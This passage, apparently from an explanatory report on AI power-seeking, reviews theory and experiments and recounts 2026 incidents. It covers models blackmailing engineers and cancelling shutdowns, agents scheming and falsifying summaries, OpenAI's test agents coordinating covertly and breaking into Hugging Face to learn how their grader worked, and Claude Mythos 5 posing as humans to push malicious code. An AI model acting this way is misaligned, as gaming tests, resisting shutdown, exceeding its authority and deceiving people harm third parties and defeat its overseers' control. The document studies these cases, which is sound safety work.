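Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged rewards don't show what a trained agent is likely to want. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disapproves of robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. His upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI system.

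### Replies for trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Training constrains an agent's goal only in the situations the agent meets during training. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

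Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and ask how many of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. Swapping the rewards of states the agent has never visited doesn't affect its behaviour in training, so the earlier counting argument applies to those states. If carrying on gives the agent access to *n* states that it can keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. The value of *n* grows as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

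The paper lists the strong assumptions its proof needs. Training must give the agent a goal, picked at random from all those that fit, and the agent must be unable to get from the new situation back to any it met in training. That last condition suits a game with a moved coin better than an office assistant, which keeps meeting familiar emails and files. Thorstad adds that models trained on a vast range of text have far less room for such mistakes than a simple game-playing agent. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act over a long run, as the simulated investment fund showed.

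*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the result does not require perfect planning, only a decision procedure that people can redirect by changing a setting. In the simplest example, the setting is a number from one to six, and the procedure chooses A if the number is one and B otherwise. It does no planning, but five of its six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" procedure, by contrast, chooses A whatever the setting. The theorem would not apply to an agent that reliably accepted shutdown regardless of its other goals, because that agent would be stubborn in this sense. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can train such an agent.

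Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proves that agents with random goals tend to choose power, under several natural definitions of it. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of situations. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones, so either might turn down a situation that offers more power by the other's standard.

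These differences matter less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. When many actors compete and seizing power is risky, Tarsney thinks the theory may be of little use in predicting what agents will do. Today's agents are in that position. Their users can revoke a token or close an account, and an agent caught exceeding its authority will probably lose its access.

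The theory gives a reason to check for power-seeking but doesn't predict how often a given model will seek power. Checking may also be difficult. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable model with the wrong goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reward the good behaviour and reinforce the wrong goals behind it. If so, a model that passes its tests may have good goals, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

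### Blackmail and cancelled shutdowns

In 2025 Anthropic ran tests in fictional companies on 16 models from several developers. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive information, and could send emails without approval. The researchers then gave the model a reason to act against its employer. Either the company was about to replace it with a newer version, or the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

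beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints the main finding. Models from every developer turned to harmful insider behaviour in at least some cases when nothing else would prevent the replacement or achieve the goal. The best-known scenario first appeared in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, which Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes. The model had access to emails implying that an engineer would soon take it offline and that the same engineer was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Sluijs (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment Threat File*, a summary of the research, gives the highest blackmail rate for any model as 96 in 100 runs.

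That rate comes from a scenario the researchers built to leave blackmail as the only way out. A real company's inbox seldom contains both a threat to an agent and the means of stopping it, and an agent can usually object, ask a question or do nothing. The experiment does show that ordinary business goals and access to email can be enough to produce blackmail that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence of a wish to survive. A model might blackmail the engineer to finish its assigned work, or because the emails resemble a thriller in which blackmail comes next.

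Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested shutdown more directly in the same year. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes the experiment in its newsletter. While working on a mundane task, agents learned that their computer was about to shut down and that they had to comply. Agents built on most of the models tried to cancel the shutdown in a non-negligible number of trials. Some justified this by arguing for self-preservation, and others by citing nonexistent instructions from their developers.

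An agent might cancel a shutdown because it gives more weight to the unfinished task than to the order to stop. The agents' justifications can't establish why they did it, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's confession couldn't establish why it acted as it did. Whatever the cause, these agents disobeyed a clear instruction to allow a shutdown, and a person trying to stop a harmful run needs that instruction to work. The tests also bear on Thorstad's argument about training, because the models had presumably read a great deal about obedience and human morality, and this did not reliably make them comply.

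### When agents scheme and when they don't

In a 2026 study, researchers tested which features of a situation make AI agents more or less likely to scheme. They placed agents in four realistic settings where the agents could covertly preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals, but could always complete the task honestly instead. They counted a run as scheming if the agent secretly took the harmful action, and they ran most conditions 100 times.

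Without any added encouragement, nearly every model schemed in about 0% of runs, even when the stakes were highest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the exception, scheming in 3% of runs in a setting about a budget. In those three runs, the agent worked out that its own deletion was the cheapest option and then falsified the figures in its summary for the user.

The researchers next added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue its goals persistently. Passages written for adversarial tests raised Gemini's scheming rate to 91%. They also led Grok 4 to scheme in all four settings, though in only 3% to 20% of runs. Passages taken from commercial products rarely had much effect, but one from the Comet web browser raised Gemini's rate to 59%, and Gemini cited the passage's wording to justify the deception. The researchers then kept Gemini and the Comet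 passage and changed other features one at a time.

| Gemini 3 Pro's situation | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| No added passage | 3% |
| Adversarial passage | 91% |
| Comet passage | 59% |
| Comet passage, without the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Comet passage, without any tools | 63% |
| Comet passage, without the threat of deletion | 3% |
| Comet passage, the agent's analysis is one input among many | 7% |
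| Comet passage, all incentives low | 1% |

Some of this is what instrumental convergence would predict for a planner trying to survive. The agent schemed much more when it faced deletion than replacement, and more when its analysis would decide the outcome.

The effect of the tools does not fit a planner with a stable goal. Removing the file-editing tool almost ended the scheming, but removing every tool brought it back, so the agent evidently did not need the missing tool to deceive. Greater oversight did not consistently reduce the scheming and sometimes increased it. When the agent was told in the prompt that the user would read the spreadsheet later, its written reasoning suggested that this had made it notice the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. The researchers conclude that associations in the prompt explain the behaviour better than a coherent strategy does.

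This is reassuring about today's models but less so about testing them. If one missing tool can change the rate from 59% to 7%, a developer who happens to test without that tool will get a misleadingly good result. Even a baseline of no scheming in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be alarming in a product that millions of people use. A more capable schemer might also behave well throughout a test because it judged that the opportunity wasn't worth the risk of detection. The models seldom mentioned that they might be in a test, but a model can notice a test and behave differently without writing that down.

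The passages that caused the trouble encourage persistence and independence, which companies want in an agent that works for hours without help. A company could therefore raise the risk by trying to make its agent more persistent.

### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have criticised much of the work on scheming. According to the Center for AI Safety, they object that some studies rely on anecdotes drawn from models in unrealistic settings and some lack a clear hypothesis or a control condition. They also find that much of the field has no rigorous definition of scheming, describes models in overly human terms, and confuses what a model can do with what it tends to do. News reports and other secondary sources then exaggerate the results.

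The blackmail experiment used a scenario built so that blackmail was the only way out. It doesn't support a headline that AI models blackmail people to survive, because it doesn't show how models usually behave or what their motives are.

The Center for AI Safety agrees with critics that anecdotes and words for mental states invite exaggeration, and that researchers should clearly mark them as informal. But it argues that words such as "thinking" can be clearer than a long mechanical description, and that researchers can't fully control how others report their work. It also thinks that researchers have to balance rigour against speed when the technology is changing rapidly.

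Another defence of contrived scenarios is that they can serve the stated purpose of Anthropic's stress tests, which was to find risky behaviour before it caused real harm. One clear case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model would never do it. The defence fails only if someone uses that case to estimate how often models blackmail people.

Better experiments answer the critics more fully than either defence does. The 2026 propensity study included the control conditions the critics had asked for, and its near-zero baselines support their suspicion that dramatic results depend heavily on the set-up. *AutoHoney*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, addresses realism with a system that automatically creates honeypots, realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, and places them in real codebases instead of an artificial test setting. For example, an agent asked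 to reorganise some code might have a chance to sabotage a monitoring system and disguise the sabotage as part of that work.

### Agents inside four AI companies

Evaluators can also avoid invented companies by examining the agents that AI developers use for their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it in May. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them.

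METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. A minimal deployment, such as a few hidden agents using spare computing power, would be a serious failure of control but far less severe than the loss of human control in Carlsmith's argument.

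An agent can also have a plausible motive without having a persistent misaligned goal, which it would carry from one task to the next. For example, an agent might start extra copies of itself to finish a difficult job sooner. Its reason for keeping them would end with the job, whereas an agent with a persistent goal would still have a reason to keep them running and to hide them from people who could shut them down. METR's conclusion about motive does not establish that agents have such a goal, and the propensity study's varying results are evidence against one in the models it tested. However, a motive that lasts only as long as a task can still lead to damage, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that July.

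## The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems and copied private data and code. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI meant to be isolated, and most of them were apparently trying to find out how the test was graded.

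Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

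### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the hack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products. It also left out the products' system prompts and the second model that reviews risky tool calls. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal service they all shared.

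The test's creators estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks unintentionally have no proper solution, because the vulnerability named in the task cannot be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%), despite many attempts. Some of these may be solvable but very hard. An agent stuck on one of them could have days to look for another way to pass.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

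### How isolated agents began to communicate

Agents had started leaving each other notes in May, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a message on the package service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity.

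On 26 June agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood how important the message board was.

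The agents were communicating again within about a day. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages on the service and used it to ask for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, set up personal mailboxes and told each other when to wait or stop. One agent with an unusually large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

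These 1,200 were a small minority of the agents in the test. Most either never found the board or never used it.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private files, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. By the afternoon, one agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines within 13 hours of that step. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

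At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents running on a model the company could not identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

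On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems, where agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nothing in the alert linked the activity to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had locked them out.

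### Why the effort brought no gain in score

Before they attacked Hugging Face, and within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without hacking the program. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Nearly all their later work was meant to get around this grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked.

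OpenAI had never switched on such a check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent could have passed by submitting a generated flag, so nothing at Hugging Face could have improved its score. The investigators did not examine the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have received passes they had not earned, though they did not need the intrusion to get them.

A higher score would not have benefited the model, because this was an evaluation and rewards change a model only during training. The agents were presumably carrying over habits that training had rewarded.

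### Four patterns in the agents' behaviour

OpenAI's analysis of the causes supports that explanation. The company discusses three patterns at length and mentions a fourth only briefly.

The first is reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface didn't allow this. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time there and was rewarded for that too. OpenAI adds that most cheating in training was milder, such as finding an answer on a public website, and that it can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate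 shortcut.

OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence. They rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to forbidden methods. Participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, which in some runs far exceeded what customers can use. Task difficulty also mattered a great deal. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. If that figure counts each task once, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700. Agents with solvable tasks may also have finished too early to find the board, so frustration need not explain the whole difference.

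OpenAI deliberately trains models to share work through an official tool, which led some to improvise their own unauthorised channels when the tool was off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

The fourth pattern is that agents take up goals from other agents. OpenAI lists messages that led other models away from their goals as one of the causes of the incident, but does not analyze them separately. The best evidence of this pattern comes from the outside investigators.

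The agents' behaviour also depended on their set-up. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its coding product, and the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The 2026 experiments on scheming found that behaviour was similarly sensitive to the prompt. Nobody asked the outside investigators to check OpenAI's result.

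### The reasons agents gave for joining

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the largest number joined. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Seeing the grader's code, learning about it or reaching it directly | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
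| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned, or taking a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents' reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because they wrote it before they acted, but it may still leave out some of the causes of their actions.

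OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions, but the investigators think most agents were more interested in the grader. In their labels, the grader is the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. Agents with either motive wanted a pass they had not earned, and the two motives overlap because the record of an earlier attempt might also show how the grader had judged it.

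They also knew that the attack was outside their task. Their instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. Wijk and colleagues scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, the agent may have misjudged what its command would affect.

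Very few agents showed restraint. The investigators found one that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), although it probably took part in the hacking.

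A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one.

### Reward hacking, borrowed goals or a search for power

Reward hacking explains how the intrusion began and what most agents hoped to get from it, but it explains less well why some of them sacrificed their own chances. To learn about the grader, agents ran experiments that could crash their own runs, and some of these experiments produced results only after the agent responsible had finished. One agent agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, although it had a large budget left. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen a generated flag and believed that the grader would fail them for it. But an agent concerned only with its own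 score would not have run an experiment that could help only others.

Goal drift through peers explains this better. The agents often wrote about helping the "collective", and one that hesitated over a risky experiment reasoned that it should obey. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to the same coordinator. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined it. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to cooperate may have led them to treat messages from strangers as instructions.

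But most agents on the board had started looking for ways to cheat before they found it, and the other agents there had the same aim. In the simulated investment fund, a new model inherited behaviour that conflicted with its assigned goal, whereas here the goal widened from passing one task to helping all the agents fool the grader. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials, so agents could overstep without a large group around them. The presence of other agents probably explains the size of the attack better than it explains the willingness to cheat.

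The agents' conduct also fits the definition of power-seeking used here, since they acquired far more access than their tasks required. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. On 13 July they regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service, though Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether or how the agents used them. Acquiring extra access is roughly what the theory of instrumental goals predicts for agents with unfinished tasks.

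There is little sign that the agents valued access for its own sake. Some gave up their own runs, which an agent trying to survive would not do. The coordinator with the large budget seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when no agent found a link between it and the programs in the test, although the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards. Some agents that lost access on 13 July waited or told the others that a credential no longer worked. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some records of their activity, apparently in small tests meant to help them deceive the grader. None of this shows how the agents would have reacted to an order to stop, because most runs ended without warning.

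On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator rights. Access can therefore outlast the agents that obtained it and build up in a shared system, even if no single agent is trying to keep it.

The evidence best supports the explanation that this was reward hacking, which grew much larger because the agents could cooperate. They sought power to pass the test, and nothing in the published record suggests they had a plan beyond that.

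### How far the investigation reached

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement with the company covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

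The investigators substantially revised their account after OpenAI gave them more transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, the company supplied about 1,200, some of which the investigators had already seen. The combined set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

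Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for any team to read in six days, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but are not confident that they would have caught it.

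In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticizes OpenAI's report. She concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate and notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. She also finds the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives had been pressing OpenAI for a fuller account since July.

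The investigators praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

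The investigators' account of what the agents did deserves a good deal of trust, because it draws on nearly complete records and largely agrees with OpenAI's. Their figures on the agents' motives are less certain. The investigators did not judge whether OpenAI took reasonable care, because the agreement excluded that question.

### The harm to Hugging Face

The intrusion caused harm, though less than the agents' access would have allowed. The agents read internal data and stole credentials. Hugging Face counted five customer datasets accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also proposed a change to one of the company's private code repositories under a misleading description, but it never became part of the product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering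 could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the intrusion to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI's agents had not faced this restriction because they had been running with such filters switched off. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers.

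The agents also did some harm to other parties. They took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored files in someone else's account at another company, which OpenAI has not named.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights that a community shares. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant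 for every proven violation.

According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public. OpenAI has disclosed other cases besides the Hugging Face intrusion, and the gap may partly reflect differences in what each side counts as losing control. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

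The two sides disagree most clearly about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models encountered impossible tasks and then each other's messages. The agents did use previously unknown flaws in the package service, and OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones before it resumed testing.

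But OpenAI's own timeline weakens the claim that the events were unexpected. Its agents had been leaving each other messages and reaching the internet since May, staff had linked the message board to ExploitGym on 27 June, and agents had taken control of the package service before the test resumed. The company concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It may not have been able to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but by 7 July it had good reason to expect agents in this test to try to get out again.

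## Other cases of agents exceeding their authority in 2026

In late July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an agent in a British government test tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. Two days after the testers noticed this, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during earlier tests. All these agents were doing hacking exercises that permitted them to attack some targets, but not the people and companies they attacked.

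### The UK institute's test

To measure how well models can hack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an agent a simulated network and asks it to retrieve a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 such runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

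Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

Bot Mutiny's news report *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later, detailed study of the worst run. The task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then saw a test machine contacting GitHub and decided to plant malware in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target installs. The project's developers had no connection to the test.

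The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer opened other code from the agent in a sandbox and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then used another fake account to vouch for the change. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants, a form of indirect prompt injection that attackers use against agents. The maintainer refused the change, but the agent kept pressing until it ran out of its token budget.

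Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had also found ways to cooperate through a shared service, though on a far larger scale.

AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within an hour. In August, AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", although some actions had limited effects. By October, AISI (2026) said more firmly that the incident had caused no real-world harm. But it acknowledged that several attacks had narrowly failed because alert people, rather than technical barriers, stopped them.

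AISI accepts some of the blame, and Willison describes the event as the institute accidentally attacking other organisations. The faulty instructions explain part of the behaviour, since they made the task appear to the agent to be impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

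AISI correctly says that the test conditions do not reflect how companies offer these models to the public. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 also get it without the filters used on Fable 5, the related public model. These organisations therefore rely more on the model's own judgement for protection.

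### Replays in which the target was real

In October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the worst run. Both replayed it from chosen points with simulated tool results, so that nothing reached the internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results. The researchers compacted the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They made up to 16 edits, adding that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

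After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. After the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit ban usually prevented the attack, but information about the victim did not, which is evidence against relying on an agent to work out the limits of its authority from the likely harm.

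Anthropic got a seemingly opposite result. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when researchers inserted a remark about possible harm to outsiders into the model's earlier text. In replays that started when the attack was well under way, the model stopped only 2% of the time, or 5% if the transcript made clear that the developers were real.

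Timing probably explains most of the difference. AISI's replay began after the agent had chosen its plan and prepared the code, so it resembles Anthropic's later replays more than the early ones. The edits also differed, since Anthropic put the worry into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI supplied facts and left the model to draw the conclusion.

Anthropic suspects that an agent can continue a course of action because it has already started it. The agents in the simulated investment fund also tended to repeat their past behaviour.

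### Why newer models attack less often

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would attack outsiders. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a party outside the task, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
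|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at an obstacle may continue once it is capable enough to get past it. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

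Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both organisations' tests. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi's team can't tell whether the models have become more careful or just better at recognising tests.

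Other results suggest that the near-zero rates depend on the scenario. When Anthropic built a challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's replay of the July run, every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes continued the attack, including Mythos 5.1. These models had inherited Mythos 5's plan, much as newer models inherited a drifting portfolio in the earlier experiments. Training has probably helped, but nobody yet knows how much of the fall in harmful actions would remain if a model saw no sign that it was being tested.

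### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In the UK case, AISI had granted internet access on purpose, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these agents reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope.

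In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model could not reach the fictional target, so it found the real company's website and broke into that instead. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The incident comprised four runs, all of which attacked the same company.

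In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials while checking the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

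The third agent, running on an unreleased research model, broke into accounts belonging to unrelated parties. It stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The first search had missed it because Anthropic did not know that those runs had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

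### How much a mistaken belief explains

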